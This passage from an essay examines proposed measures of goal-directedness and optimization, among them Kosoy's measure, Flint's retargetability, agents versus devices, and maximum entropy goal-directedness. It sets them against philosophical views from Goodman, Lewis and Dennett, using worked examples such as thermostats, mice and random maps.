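Armstrong answered with an analogy of two fully compressed files. One unpacks into an image, and the other into the same image plus a second, complicated one. The second file has to be larger unless there is a simple way to derive the second image from the first. The first image stands for the policy and the second for the list of a person's biases, and nobody has found a simple way to derive the biases from the policy. He also thought the physics comparison failed, because physicists are trying to predict events, whereas we already know the policy and still have to decide how to divide it up.

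Kokotajlo seems right that the conjecture remains open. But even if he is right about the simplest pair, the wish to lose is only slightly more complex than the wish to win. If the two minus signs add 5 bits, simplicity favours the wish to win by 32 to 1, but a different reasonable language could easily reverse that preference.

### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematics of AI alignment, has proposed a measure that penalizes complex goals and also requires the behaviour to be difficult. She starts from a similar problem, which is that any policy is perfect for a reward function that rewards only following it. Requiring a simple goal and a complex policy isn't enough, because a short program can find the best policy by exhaustive search. Perfect chess, for example, takes barely more bits to describe than the rules of chess.

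Her first solution was to charge for computing time and memory as well as for program length. She later concluded that a version without these extra charges also works. It uses the *Solomonoff prior*, which considers every environment that a program could describe and gives more weight to shorter programs. In her definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some beliefs ζ and a utility function U for which every policy π′ that does at least as well as π satisfies:

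K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity, and "at least as well" refers to expected utility under the beliefs ζ. The term D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the relative entropy between the Solomonoff prior ζ₀ and those beliefs, so it penalizes peculiar beliefs. The simplest policy that performs at least as well must be at least g bits more complex than the goal and beliefs combined. Kosoy notes that if we hold the goal and beliefs fixed, this is essentially Yudkowsky's measure, with policies as the outcomes and simpler policies more probable by default.

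Since π does as well as itself, its score can't exceed K(π) − K(U). The contrived goal "do exactly what π does" is about as complex as π, so it leaves a score of about zero. The simple physical systems that passed the description charge also get low scores. For example, the halving rule, treated as a policy for choosing the next state, takes only a few bits to describe, so its score is at most a few bits.

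The random map scores badly because a much simpler policy does at least as well, not because its own rule is very complex. If the goal is to be in one of the 1,253 recurrent states, the simpler policy is to go straight to one of them and stay there. Describing that policy takes a few dozen bits, while describing the goal takes about 13,900.

Kosoy's measure still depends on the language, but only up to a constant, like Kolmogorov complexity itself. She conjectures that a high score is unlikely to arise by chance, which would parallel the guarantee that Kraft's inequality gives for targets. She also conjectures that if a policy scores high enough on two goals, those goals must favour nearly the same behaviour. She contrasts this with Armstrong's view that behaviour can't reveal preferences. She later said that her formal statement of this second conjecture was probably false, but that a different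 version might work.

The measure can also distinguish wanting to win from wanting to lose. A good chess player does very badly at losing, and a simple policy like giving away pieces does better, so "wants to lose" gets a low score. But this works only because the measure gives high scores to goals that the system achieves well. Scoring goals this way is, in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, an assumption about the planner.

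A 2018 method by Orseau and colleagues relies on a similar assumption. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes it as estimating the probability that a system is an agent and not "just a device". The method gives more weight to simpler utility functions and assumes that an agent takes the best action for its goal, apart from occasional random actions. Under that assumption, the thermostat with the faulty sensor looks like a competent thermostat with a goal of 25°C.

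## Can retargeting or a rival explanation separate real targets from arbitrary ones?

Someone who only watches the room will conclude that the thermostat with the faulty sensor has a target of 25°C, although its dial is set to 20. If they turn the dial to 21 and the room settles at 26°C, they learn that the target moves with the dial. So we can learn things by redirecting a system that we can't learn by watching it reach one target. We can also remove one of its parts, or check whether an explanation without goals fits its behaviour just as well.

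### Turning the dial

Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a microscopic change would turn it into another optimizing system with a different target. One example is a robot whose goal is to move a vase to a certain spot. Changing a few registers in its memory would make it take the vase somewhere else just as reliably. A ball in a valley is not retargetable, because in general no microscopic change will make it roll elsewhere. Flint puts trees in between, because a tree would need the same genetic change in all of its cells at once to grow leaves of a different shape.

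The same idea came up in an online argument about whether water flowing downhill is optimizing anything. One participant thought it isn't, because it is hard to see how anyone could change what "downhill" means for water, whereas a change in the environment redirects natural selection, and training can change a person's tastes and so their choices. This participant would have counted iron balls rolling on a table with adjustable magnets underneath as optimizing. The other participant replied that water can already perform gradient descent on any surface someone builds for it, and that retargetability is not part of the usual meaning of optimization.

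We can put a number on retargetability. Suppose a thermostat has 16 settings, one for each degree from 15°C to 30°C, and brings the room to the chosen temperature from every start. Someone picks a setting at random. The amount that the final temperature reveals about the setting is:

information = H(outcome) − H(outcome | dial)

Here H is the average uncertainty in bits. Before we look at the dial, all 16 outcomes are equally likely, so the first term is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Once we know the setting, no uncertainty remains, so the second term is zero. The dial therefore carries 4 bits to the outcome. A fixed valley has no dial and only one outcome, so its value is 0 bits.

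If the thermostat reaches the chosen temperature only 90% of the time, and otherwise ends up at one of the other 15 at random, the score falls to 3.1 bits. The faulty sensor doesn't lower the score, because the outcomes now run from 20°C to 35°C but still identify the setting. So the score shows that the dial controls the room's temperature, but not that 20 on the dial should mean 20°C.

The starting state has to vary during this test. Consider a machine that adds the experimenter's number to a number it already holds, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. If it always starts at 0, the experimenter's number can be worked out from the result, and the machine scores 4 bits. If all 16 starting values are equally likely, the result carries no information about the experimenter's number, and the score is zero. Similarly, nudging a billiard ball changes where the balls stop, but their final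 arrangement also depends on everything else about their motion, so they don't converge on the new arrangement from other starting states.

The valley scored zero only because no one was allowed to alter it. Tilting it moves its lowest point, so sixteen different tilts can give sixteen resting places. With each tilt, the ball rolls to the new lowest point from anywhere in the valley, so the valley scores 4 bits, the same as the thermostat.

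A trough balanced on a pivot would tip at the touch of a finger, so it wouldn't be enough for Flint to reply that tilting a valley isn't a microscopic change. A tray with 16 cups also scores 4 bits without any tilting, if we drop a marble onto it and call the choice of cup the control and the position within the cup the starting state. An analyst who chooses the control after seeing how a system works can find one for almost any system, so the permitted control has to be fixed in advance, like the list of perturbations.

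One commenter on Flint's essay noticed a pattern that might help separate real targets from arbitrary ones: an agent is easier to retarget by interfering with what comes before its decisions than with what comes after. We can make a thermostat aim for a warmer room by turning up the dial or by tampering with its sensor so that it reads too low. If we weaken the heater instead, the thermostat just runs it for longer. A valley has no obvious decision point that would separate these two kinds of interference.

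Even with the control fixed in advance, the targets can be arbitrary. Suppose the million-state random map has a switch with 16 positions, each selecting a different random rule. Each rule leads to its own set of recurrent states, and any two sets share only one or two states, so the switch's position can almost always be identified from the final state. The map therefore scores nearly 4 bits, even though all 16 targets are arbitrary.

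To exclude this case, we also have to name the targets in advance. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) defines a *goal-conditioned* policy as one that takes a requested goal as part of its input. It requires the policy to meet the standard for every goal in a stated set, from every state. The random map would fail unless someone had happened to request its recurrent states.

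### Taking a part away

Under some definitions of optimization, a system optimizes whatever would have gone much worse without it. This seems natural for the robot that lifts the ball over the barrier, since the ball would otherwise get stuck in the valley. Filan offers his own liver as a counterexample. Without it he would die and stop earning money, so his bank balance would be much lower. It is also hard to imagine anything else the liver could do, with the rest of his body unchanged, that would make him much richer. These definitions therefore imply that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

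Filan thinks it is more accurate to say that the liver breaks down waste products, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion than to say that it optimizes his income. He later said that a liver should count as an optimizer, just not of income. The removal test finds parts a system can't do without, and the liver is necessary for nearly everything he does. If he took up chess, his liver would count as optimizing his chess by the same test.

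The test can also miss parts that contribute to the result. If a room has two heaters and either can keep it warm alone, removing either one makes no difference, so neither counts as necessary under the test. A commenter on Flint's essay made a similar point about an AI that keeps working when one of its servers fails.

Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system whose target is a high bank balance, and that the liver is one of many parts this system needs. He rejects the question of which part is the optimizer, comparing it to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. This seems right about the liver, but it doesn't help us choose targets, because Flint has already assumed that the person wants money.

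One reader of Filan's post suggested repairing the test by crediting the liver with a more immediate effect. The liver raises its owner's bank balance only by keeping the owner healthy, so it is better described as optimizing health. The reader also noted that this repair needs a penalty on complicated goals. Otherwise the most immediate effect would always count as the goal, and everything would be optimizing exactly what it physically does.

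Another reader suggested that an optimizer must sense what it optimizes and have at least two ways of affecting it. The liver responds to the blood but not to the bank balance. We could check this by changing the balance and seeing whether the liver behaves differently, which is close to a retargeting test. A bottle cap fails because it senses nothing. Bubbles in boiling water move towards lower pressure, so they might pass, but only if we say they could have gone elsewhere.

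Filan wanted a definition based on a system's internal workings, but in a later review of the post he said he knew of none. He was wary of defining an optimizer as something whose behaviour is better predicted by assuming a goal than by a mechanical account. Anyone with a program's source code can compute its behaviour mechanically, so this definition fails when we understand the program best.

### Agents and devices

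*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison between a goal and a mechanical account into a calculation. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain the same system either by its physical workings or as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A goal is the better explanation for the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo, because "it wants to win" is short, whereas a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "heat the room if it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

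The method compares two hypotheses about a sequence of actions. If the system is a *device*, it follows a rule that leads from what it has observed and done so far to its next action. If it is an *agent*, it has a utility function and usually takes the best action for it, with some probability ε of doing something else. Each hypothesis covers many possible rules or goals and averages over them. Let M_d be the probability that the device hypothesis gives to the observed actions, and M_g the probability that the agent hypothesis gives them. If both hypotheses are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

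P(agent | actions) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle moves one square at a time. A device can react only to its last move and what is in front of it. That gives 24 situations and 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) possible rules, not counting occasional random moves. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons.

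| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | Device | Close to certain |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
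| 100 random steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient path to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct path to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours.

The result for the triangle that changes direction depends heavily on whether we assume agents can switch goals. The odds in the table are for agents that can. If an agent has to keep the same goal throughout, the odds favor the device explanation by about a trillion to one.

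The result also depends on which rival hypotheses are compared. For the random steps, a model that expects every move to be random would give the path about 20 times the probability that the device hypothesis does. The device hypothesis comes out ahead only because the agent hypothesis fits even worse. Similarly, a goal of avoiding walls might explain why one triangle turns at them, but the calculation didn't include that goal because the list contains only balloons.

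A short list like this keeps out post-hoc targets, but someone has to write it. Orseau and colleagues also describe a version without a list. In that version, devices and goals can be anything a program can express, and shorter programs get more weight. The possible devices then include a planning program with a goal written into it, which behaves exactly like an agent. If the planning program is 1,000 bits long, the agent explanation's advantage over the device explanation can never exceed about 1,000 bits, however long we watch.

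They suggest penalizing slow programs too, so that planning counts against a device. But the method doesn't penalize agents for planning, so now everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty on complicated goals, though it's hard to see why doubling is the right amount. They do say that the resulting probability is subjective and reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

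### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* compares a goal with random behaviour instead of with a mechanical account. It defines *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) as how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each average utility that the system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does.
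2. From these policies, choose the one that best predicts what the system actually does, and call it q.
3. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction that gives every available action the same probability.

As a formula, with n for the number of actions available at each decision:

MEG = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(action | situation) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. When there is only one decision, the policies in the first step choose each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power β × (expected utility). If β is zero, the system acts at random. It nearly always takes the best action when β is large and positive, and the worst when β is large and negative.

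The paper's example is a mouse with some cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best q also gives that direction a probability of 80%, so the average of log₂ q is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72. A random prediction would give log₂(1/2) = −1, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. If it always went towards the cheese, it would score 1 bit. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69.)

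A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defends this score by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and mentions that we could give these cases a minus sign.

Using random action as the baseline makes the score depend on how the analyst lists the actions. If we distinguish four ways of going left and four of going right, the mouse that always goes to the cheese still scores 1 bit. This improves on the convergence score, which dummy variables can inflate. But if we distinguish one way of going left and seven of going right, the score rises to 1.6 bits, although the mouse behaves the same way.

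### Fitting a goal to the behaviour

So far, the analyst has supplied the utility function. When that function is unknown, the analyst can instead supply a class of functions and take the highest MEG score any of them achieves. The analyst can also choose only some target variables, in which case the class contains every utility function of those variables. If the mouse's target variable is whether it gets the cheese, there are only three cases, since it can prefer getting the cheese, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent.

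*Measuring Goal-Directedness* shows what can happen when we fit the goal to the behaviour. In its experiment, an agent has to cross CliffWorld, a windy 4-by-10 grid, from one corner to another without falling off a cliff. The experimenters enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated the MEG of the best policy at each size. The scores below use natural logarithms, and those for the fitted utility function are averages over several runs.

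| Squares in the goal | Score with the actual reward | Score with a fitted utility function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score with the actual reward falls by about half, because a larger goal is easier to reach and reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. The other score stays high, because the best policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better. With four goal squares, the fitted goal scores nearly twice as much as the actual one. This is the same problem as the house with crooked doors, which made a higher-scoring target than the house in the blueprint. (In the first row, the fitted score is lower because the search isn't guaranteed to find the best function.)

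If we allow every utility function, the measure becomes trivial. Suppose a system always takes the same one of eight actions. A utility function that gives 1 to this action and 0 to the other seven predicts it perfectly, so the system scores log₂ 1 − log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. This utility function only restates what the system does, and a similar one would give the same score for any of the other seven actions. If the utility function can depend on both the present state and the next one, the random map scores about 20 bits at every step, because each successor is one of a million possible states.

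*Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions, so it wouldn't be very informative to measure a language model against the text it produces. The paper instead defines utility on variables that don't include the actions, such as the states of the environment. (It also mentions penalizing complex utility functions.) This works only if the actions don't leave a clear record in those variables. If each of the eight actions leads to a different room, a utility function defined on the rooms gets 3 bits again.

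The analyst can't use the scores to choose the variables either. The paper proves that if a system's actions affect a distant variable only through a nearer one, MEG is at least as high for the nearer variable. So if the liver affects its owner's bank balance only through their health, its score for health is at least as high as its score for the balance. But its score for whatever it does to keep its owner healthy is also at least as high as its score for health, which is what the reader who proposed crediting immediate effects had worried about.

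A system can have a high MEG without being retargetable. For example, we can treat the thermostat as a system that chooses one of 16 final temperatures. With its dial glued at 20, it scores 4 bits for the goal of a 20°C room, even though the glued dial carries no information. If someone turns the dial at random instead, the thermostat scores zero for any utility function of the temperature alone, but 4 bits if the function can also depend on the dial. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* makes the same point about agents that follow instructions, which can look aimless unless the analyst includes the instruction among the target variables.

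### Objections to MEG

An online reviewer objected that MEG can mistake an accident for a goal. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to seal a water bottle, but it won't adapt if someone changes the size of the opening. The reviewer preferred an earlier method by Kenton and colleagues, which looks for systems that adapt when someone changes how their environment works. But that method requires the analyst to label some variables as "mechanisms". According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, the method identifies an agent in the mouse example with these labels but not without them, although the two models are essentially the same. The analyst again has to say in advance which changes count.

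The paper accepts part of the criticism. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations a system meets, so two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference in their actions leads them to spend their time in different places. The paper suggests that testing behaviour after outside changes might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leaves this to future work.

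The reviewer also found it odd that a policy is sure of the maximum score only if no other policy does equally well. One of the paper's authors replied that this is intentional. If many policies are equally good, a system is more likely to have hit on one of them by accident. When the utility function is constant, every policy is optimal, and none should count as evidence of a goal. (The author also agreed that the original proof that MEG is never negative was wrong, and replaced it.)

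Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise further objections, as part of an argument that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Three of them are variations on the mouse:

- There is no cheese in the grid, so every strategy is equally good and random wandering looks the same as searching for cheese.
- A stone that craves cheese replaces the mouse. It can't move, so its best behaviour is the same as its random behaviour.
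- A black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

MEG gives zero in all three cases if the utility depends only on the final result, because the system can't affect that result. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this for the missing cheese, but point out that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. This objection seems weak, since they are all equal at zero. A better one is that a mouse that searches an empty grid very thoroughly for cheese also scores zero. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* allows for this by treating MEG as a measure of evidence and warning that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals.

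The black hole is a harder case because the score depends on how we describe what happened. If the target variable records which side the mouse entered from, a mouse that always goes left scores 1 bit for wanting to enter on that side.

This leads to what Rajcic and Søgaard call the problem of granularity. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. In general, we can always narrow a goal by adding another statement to its description, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell from behaviour whether a system has the broader or the narrower goal. This objection is serious, and the CliffWorld results support it, because a goal narrower than the actual one scored higher.

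We could settle some of these cases by experiment. If someone replaces the cheese with a different piece and the mouse still comes, it didn't want only the first piece. But an experiment can only rule out alternatives that somebody has thought of.

Rajcic and Søgaard's last technical objection concerns two mice that choose at the same time, each responding to the other's choice. A causal diagram then contains a loop, which the method behind MEG doesn't allow. We could avoid the loop by having each mouse respond to the other's previous move, but its best move would still depend on the other mouse's strategy. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that methods from game theory can handle this, but that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits where anyone can use MEG, but it doesn't make targets any more arbitrary.

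*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different measure, which Rajcic and Søgaard think could help with the stone and the black hole. It compares an agent's performance on a task with what the agent could have achieved by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that it did as well as it could, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. For example, if random moves would build a tower two blocks high, full effort would build one of ten blocks, and the agent builds one of eight, it scores (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.75. This no longer confuses inability with a lack of effort, provided that someone has estimated the agent's abilities correctly. (A score above 1 shows that they haven't.)

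This measure avoids post-hoc targets because the experimenter sets the task before the agent begins. It suits systems that take instructions, but it can't detect a goal that nobody asked for. If the task is to build a tower, an agent that builds it as well as it can scores 1, even if it also arranges the leftover blocks by colour every time.

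## Is there a fact about the target, and does it matter if everything optimizes?

Some facts about targets depend only on the system's states and rule, not on who is analyzing it. The halving system ends at 0 from all sixteen starting states and stays there. So a set of states is a correct target, in the sense that the system always ends up inside it for good, exactly when the set contains 0. Of the 65,536 subsets of the sixteen states, 32,768 contain 0, and the smallest of these contains only 0.

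More generally, in any finite system with a fixed rule, the set of recurrent states is the smallest set that the system eventually enters and never leaves, whatever state it starts in. Flint seems to have facts like this in mind when he writes in *The ground of optimization* that people discover optimizing systems rather than design them. In his view, the world is full of basins, and people care about them because they can push the world into one and then stop intervening.

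However, the smallest correct target is often not the one people have in mind. For the builders who always hang the doors slightly crooked, it contains only houses with crooked doors. The set of houses that match the blueprint in every other respect is also a correct target, and so are a huge number of larger sets. The dynamics don't determine which of these sets matters, and the dispute is about whether anything else does.

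### Which targets feel natural

One commenter on Flint's essay argues that, in practice, whether we call a system an optimizer depends mostly on whether the states it evolves towards feel to us like a natural class, and that what feels natural depends on what we have seen before.

Suppose a machine plays chess against itself, and every game ends with Black in checkmate. A chess player will notice the target after a few games. To someone who doesn't know chess, the final positions will seem unrelated, and they may conclude that the machine has no target.

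These two people differ in what they notice, but the positions do have something in common, and the newcomer could learn the rules and check. Experience can also make an arbitrary set feel natural, though. Someone with a very good memory who watched the million-state random map for years would come to recognize its 1,253 or so recurrent states as old friends, and those states would still share nothing except that the rule leads to them. (Description languages have a similar bias, since they tend to have short names for whatever their users often talk about.)

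The comment is probably right about how people judge. It would explain why Flint's readers disagree so much about billiard tables and metal bars. But it doesn't show that there is no fact for them to be right or wrong about.

### Choosing a reference frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that agency depends on the observer. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that nobody can measure it without first choosing a *reference frame*. They take four conditions for agency, largely from earlier philosophical work, and find that each one requires a choice.

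| Condition | What someone has to choose | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system is separate from its surroundings | A boundary | A stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the world |
| It is the source of its own actions | The variables in a causal model | Some choices of variables reveal an agent and others don't |
| It has a goal | A principle for telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones | A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock |
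| It adapts its behaviour to the goal | Which changes in behaviour count as adapting | A fixed rule responds differently to different inputs, but always in the same way to the same input |

Samengo's observers face the first choice when they draw a boundary around a subsystem, but the third choice is the closest to choosing a target. Abel and colleagues argue that we can explain any system with outputs as if it had a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal "set the temperature to 20°C". They also cite a classical result about inferring rewards from behaviour, that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with anything a system does. We can rule out some of these goals, for example by preferring simple ones, but that preference is a further commitment. They conclude that for nearly all systems, whether they are meaningfully goal-directed depends on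 "a reference point whose choice is arbitrary".

Their examples show that we need a reference point, but give much less support for the word "arbitrary". A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground. The passenger has no speed until someone picks a frame, but after that the speed is a matter of fact. Claims about targets can work the same way. "The halving system optimizes" is incomplete, but "the halving system goes from any of its sixteen states to 0 within four steps" is true for everyone, and the same claim about 5 is false.

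Abel and colleagues quote a 1963 remark about adaptive systems by Lotfi Zadeh, who later founded fuzzy logic. Zadeh thought that every system adapts to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to. This supports the view of Abel and colleagues that adaptivity depends on a frame. But it also replaces the question of whether a system adapts, which has the same answer for every system, with one whose answer varies. A thermostat adapts to the weather and not to the price of gas, and anyone can confirm this by changing each in turn.

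Zadeh's remark also applies to post-hoc targets. Every deterministic system ends up in some set of states, so asking which sets a system ends up in, and from which starting states, is more informative. Someone has to state which set is the target, but that doesn't make the choice arbitrary.

Abel and colleagues leave some room for this reply. Their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof, and they say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. One principle they mention is to choose the frame that best predicts or explains what a system does. A sceptic could answer that this only replaces the choice of frame with a choice of what to predict, and people want to predict different things. The person who pays for the heating cares about the room's temperature, while the person who repairs the thermostat cares about the sensor's error. That seems true, but neither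 picked their interest at random, and each can be wrong about what the thermostat will do.

### Is the target written inside the system?

Another way to avoid choosing a target is to look for one that the system already contains, such as the blueprint Flint's builders have or the dial on a thermostat. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this won't work in general, which is partly why they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

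They point out that very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, so there may be no common sign to look for. A goal can also lie partly outside the system. A mouse may learn to find cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow, and an astronaut on her way to the Evening Star is on her way to Venus whether or not she knows it. They also cite research on brain cells in mice that track the animal's progress through a task. On their reading, a mouse can reach the goal without representing the goal itself.

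Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to predict, from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which task the network had learned. The program did no better than guessing. They take this as a sign that networks don't directly encode goals.

The experiment probably does not show this. The weights determine how a network sorts every point. If two networks sort some points differently, their weights must differ, and we could find the difference by running both networks on those points. If they sort every point alike, it is hard to see why they should have different goals. So the experiment supports the weaker conclusion that raw weights are hard to read.

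Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a measure of goal-directedness reveals only a relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. This may be right, but relations can be objective. Whether a key fits a lock depends on both the key and the lock, but not on anyone's opinion. In their discussion of alternative views, they concede that such measures aren't fundamentally misguided. They ask researchers to make the assumptions prominent and to use the measures only where they are appropriate, so the choice of target set is again something to state.

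They would probably still resist the comparison with the key, because they think several interpretations of the same behaviour can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. The problem of granularity supports their view, but it is less serious for target sets. "The mouse ends up with this piece of cheese" and "the mouse ends up with some cheese" can both be true, just as {0} and {0, 1} are both correct targets for the halving system. The two descriptions conflict only when we ask which outcome the mouse is really after.

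### Goodman, Lewis and Dennett

Philosophers have long disagreed about a similar question: whether some groupings are better than others regardless of what anyone thinks. Nelson Goodman gave the best-known puzzle in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing *grue* if it is either green and examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2100, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims imply different colors for emeralds first examined on or after that date.

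Grue sounds artificial to us because its definition mentions a date. But if we also define *bleen* with the colours reversed, someone who grew up with these two words would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2100 and bleen otherwise", so green would sound artificial to them.

We can construct targets in the same way. The target "20°C until 2100 and 5°C afterwards" fits every reading taken so far from a thermostat set to 20°C, and new runs won't provide evidence against it until 2100.

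Goodman's answer was to prefer words that people have often used in past predictions, such as "green" rather than "grue". He called these words *entrenched*. Entrenchment depends on how people have used language, so Goodman's answer is close to the commenter's view that naturalness comes from past experience.

David Lewis thought the difference lies in the world. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he accepted that for any collection of things, however miscellaneous, there is a property that only those things have. But he held that a small minority of properties are *natural*, meaning that things that share them really resemble each other. The most natural are the properties of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the more simply we can define them in terms of these.

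Lewis applied this to desires as well. For example, we could explain a person's behaviour by a basic desire for long life, or by a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Lewis thought a correct interpretation would favour the first desire because it is more natural.

Dennett took a middle position in *Real Patterns* (1991). He counted a pattern as real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing them piece by piece, even if nobody has noticed it. In the Game of Life, for instance, we can predict where a glider will be by working out the next state of every cell. It takes much less effort to assume that the glider will keep travelling diagonally, though this prediction fails if it hits something. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are such patterns in people's behaviour. He also allowed that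 the same data can contain more than one real pattern. One observer may prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions and another a complicated pattern with few, and there may be no further fact about which of them is right.

Suppose a thermometer with 16 possible readings records a room's temperature every hour. A list of 100 readings takes 400 bits. One observer says "always 20°C", which is wrong ten times. Another says "20°C, but 18°C from three to five in the morning", which is wrong twice. If the first description takes 80 bits and the second takes 144, we also have to add the cost of listing the exceptions:

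| Readings | Plain list | "Always 20°C" | "18°C from three to five" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 400 bits | 80 + 86 = 166 bits | 144 + 22 = 166 bits |
| 1,000 | 4,000 bits | 80 + 860 = 940 bits | 144 + 220 = 364 bits |

Both patterns are real by Dennett's standard, and after 100 readings neither is better. After 1,000 readings, the second is much better, so more data can settle some disagreements that at first seem a matter of taste. An observer who only wants to know whether to bring a sweater may still prefer the first.

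These three views disagree about which targets we may use:

| Target | Goodman | Lewis | Dennett |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A house that matches the blueprint | Good, because people often make predictions about houses | Poor, because a definition in terms of fundamental physics would be enormously long | Good, because it helps to predict what the builders will do |
| All billiard balls at rest | Good | Very good, because it mentions only velocity | Good |
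| The random map's recurrent states | Poor | Poor | Good after about 1,440 runs |
| 20°C until 2100, then 5°C | Poor | Poor | Poor, because "20°C" fits equally well and is shorter |

Lewis's view gives the strangest results when applied to optimization. It ranks targets by naturalness, independently of any observer, as a believer in real targets would want, but it puts billiard balls that have stopped moving far above a finished house or a healthy bank balance. Lewis could reply that naturalness is only one consideration and that an interpretation must also make sense of what the builders do, but then naturalness isn't what picks out the house.

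Dennett's view handles the house better, but it also allows the house with crooked doors, and it allows the random map's recurrent states once there are enough runs to justify listing them. His standard can exclude targets that don't help to predict anything, including most that an analyst has taken from a single run, but not a gerrymandered target that a system reliably reaches.

### Everything has a goal of some kind

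Flint's definition at least makes the analyst use the rule that the system really follows. An analyst who can also choose what the system believes has more freedom, and McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how much. (The "intentional stance" is Dennett's term for treating a system as a rational agent.)

They describe a system only by its outward behaviour. At each step the system produces an output, possibly at random, and receives an input, and both can affect what it does next. They imagine a theorist who knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is much more than anyone could learn by watching it.

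The theorist pairs the system with an imagined *teleo-environment*. The environment sends the system inputs that can depend on its outputs, and marks each step as a success or not, but the system can't see these marks. If no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once, the theorist may interpret the system as a perfectly rational agent that believes it is in that environment and wants to succeed at least once. The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one.

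McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one such interpretation, although it may be trivial. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, then any behaviour is optimal, including a rock's.

We might try to exclude such cases by requiring the system's behaviour to be the only optimal one, so that anyone who knew the beliefs and the goal could work out what the system would do. But this excludes much less than we might hope, because McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems that meet the requirement are exactly the deterministic ones.

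Every deterministic system meets it, and a light that alternates between red and green forever shows why. We can interpret the light as believing that its environment tosses a coin after each correct flash and marks a success if the coin lands heads, but marks no more successes after a wrong flash. In that environment, only a light that never breaks the pattern will eventually succeed with probability 1. A light that goes wrong on the third flash, for example, gets only two tosses, so its chance is 75%.

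A light that flashes colours at random can't meet the requirement. If flashing red gives an 80% chance of success and flashing green gives 60%, choosing between them with a fair coin gives 70%, which is worse than always flashing red. If the two colours are equally good, choosing at random is only as good as either.

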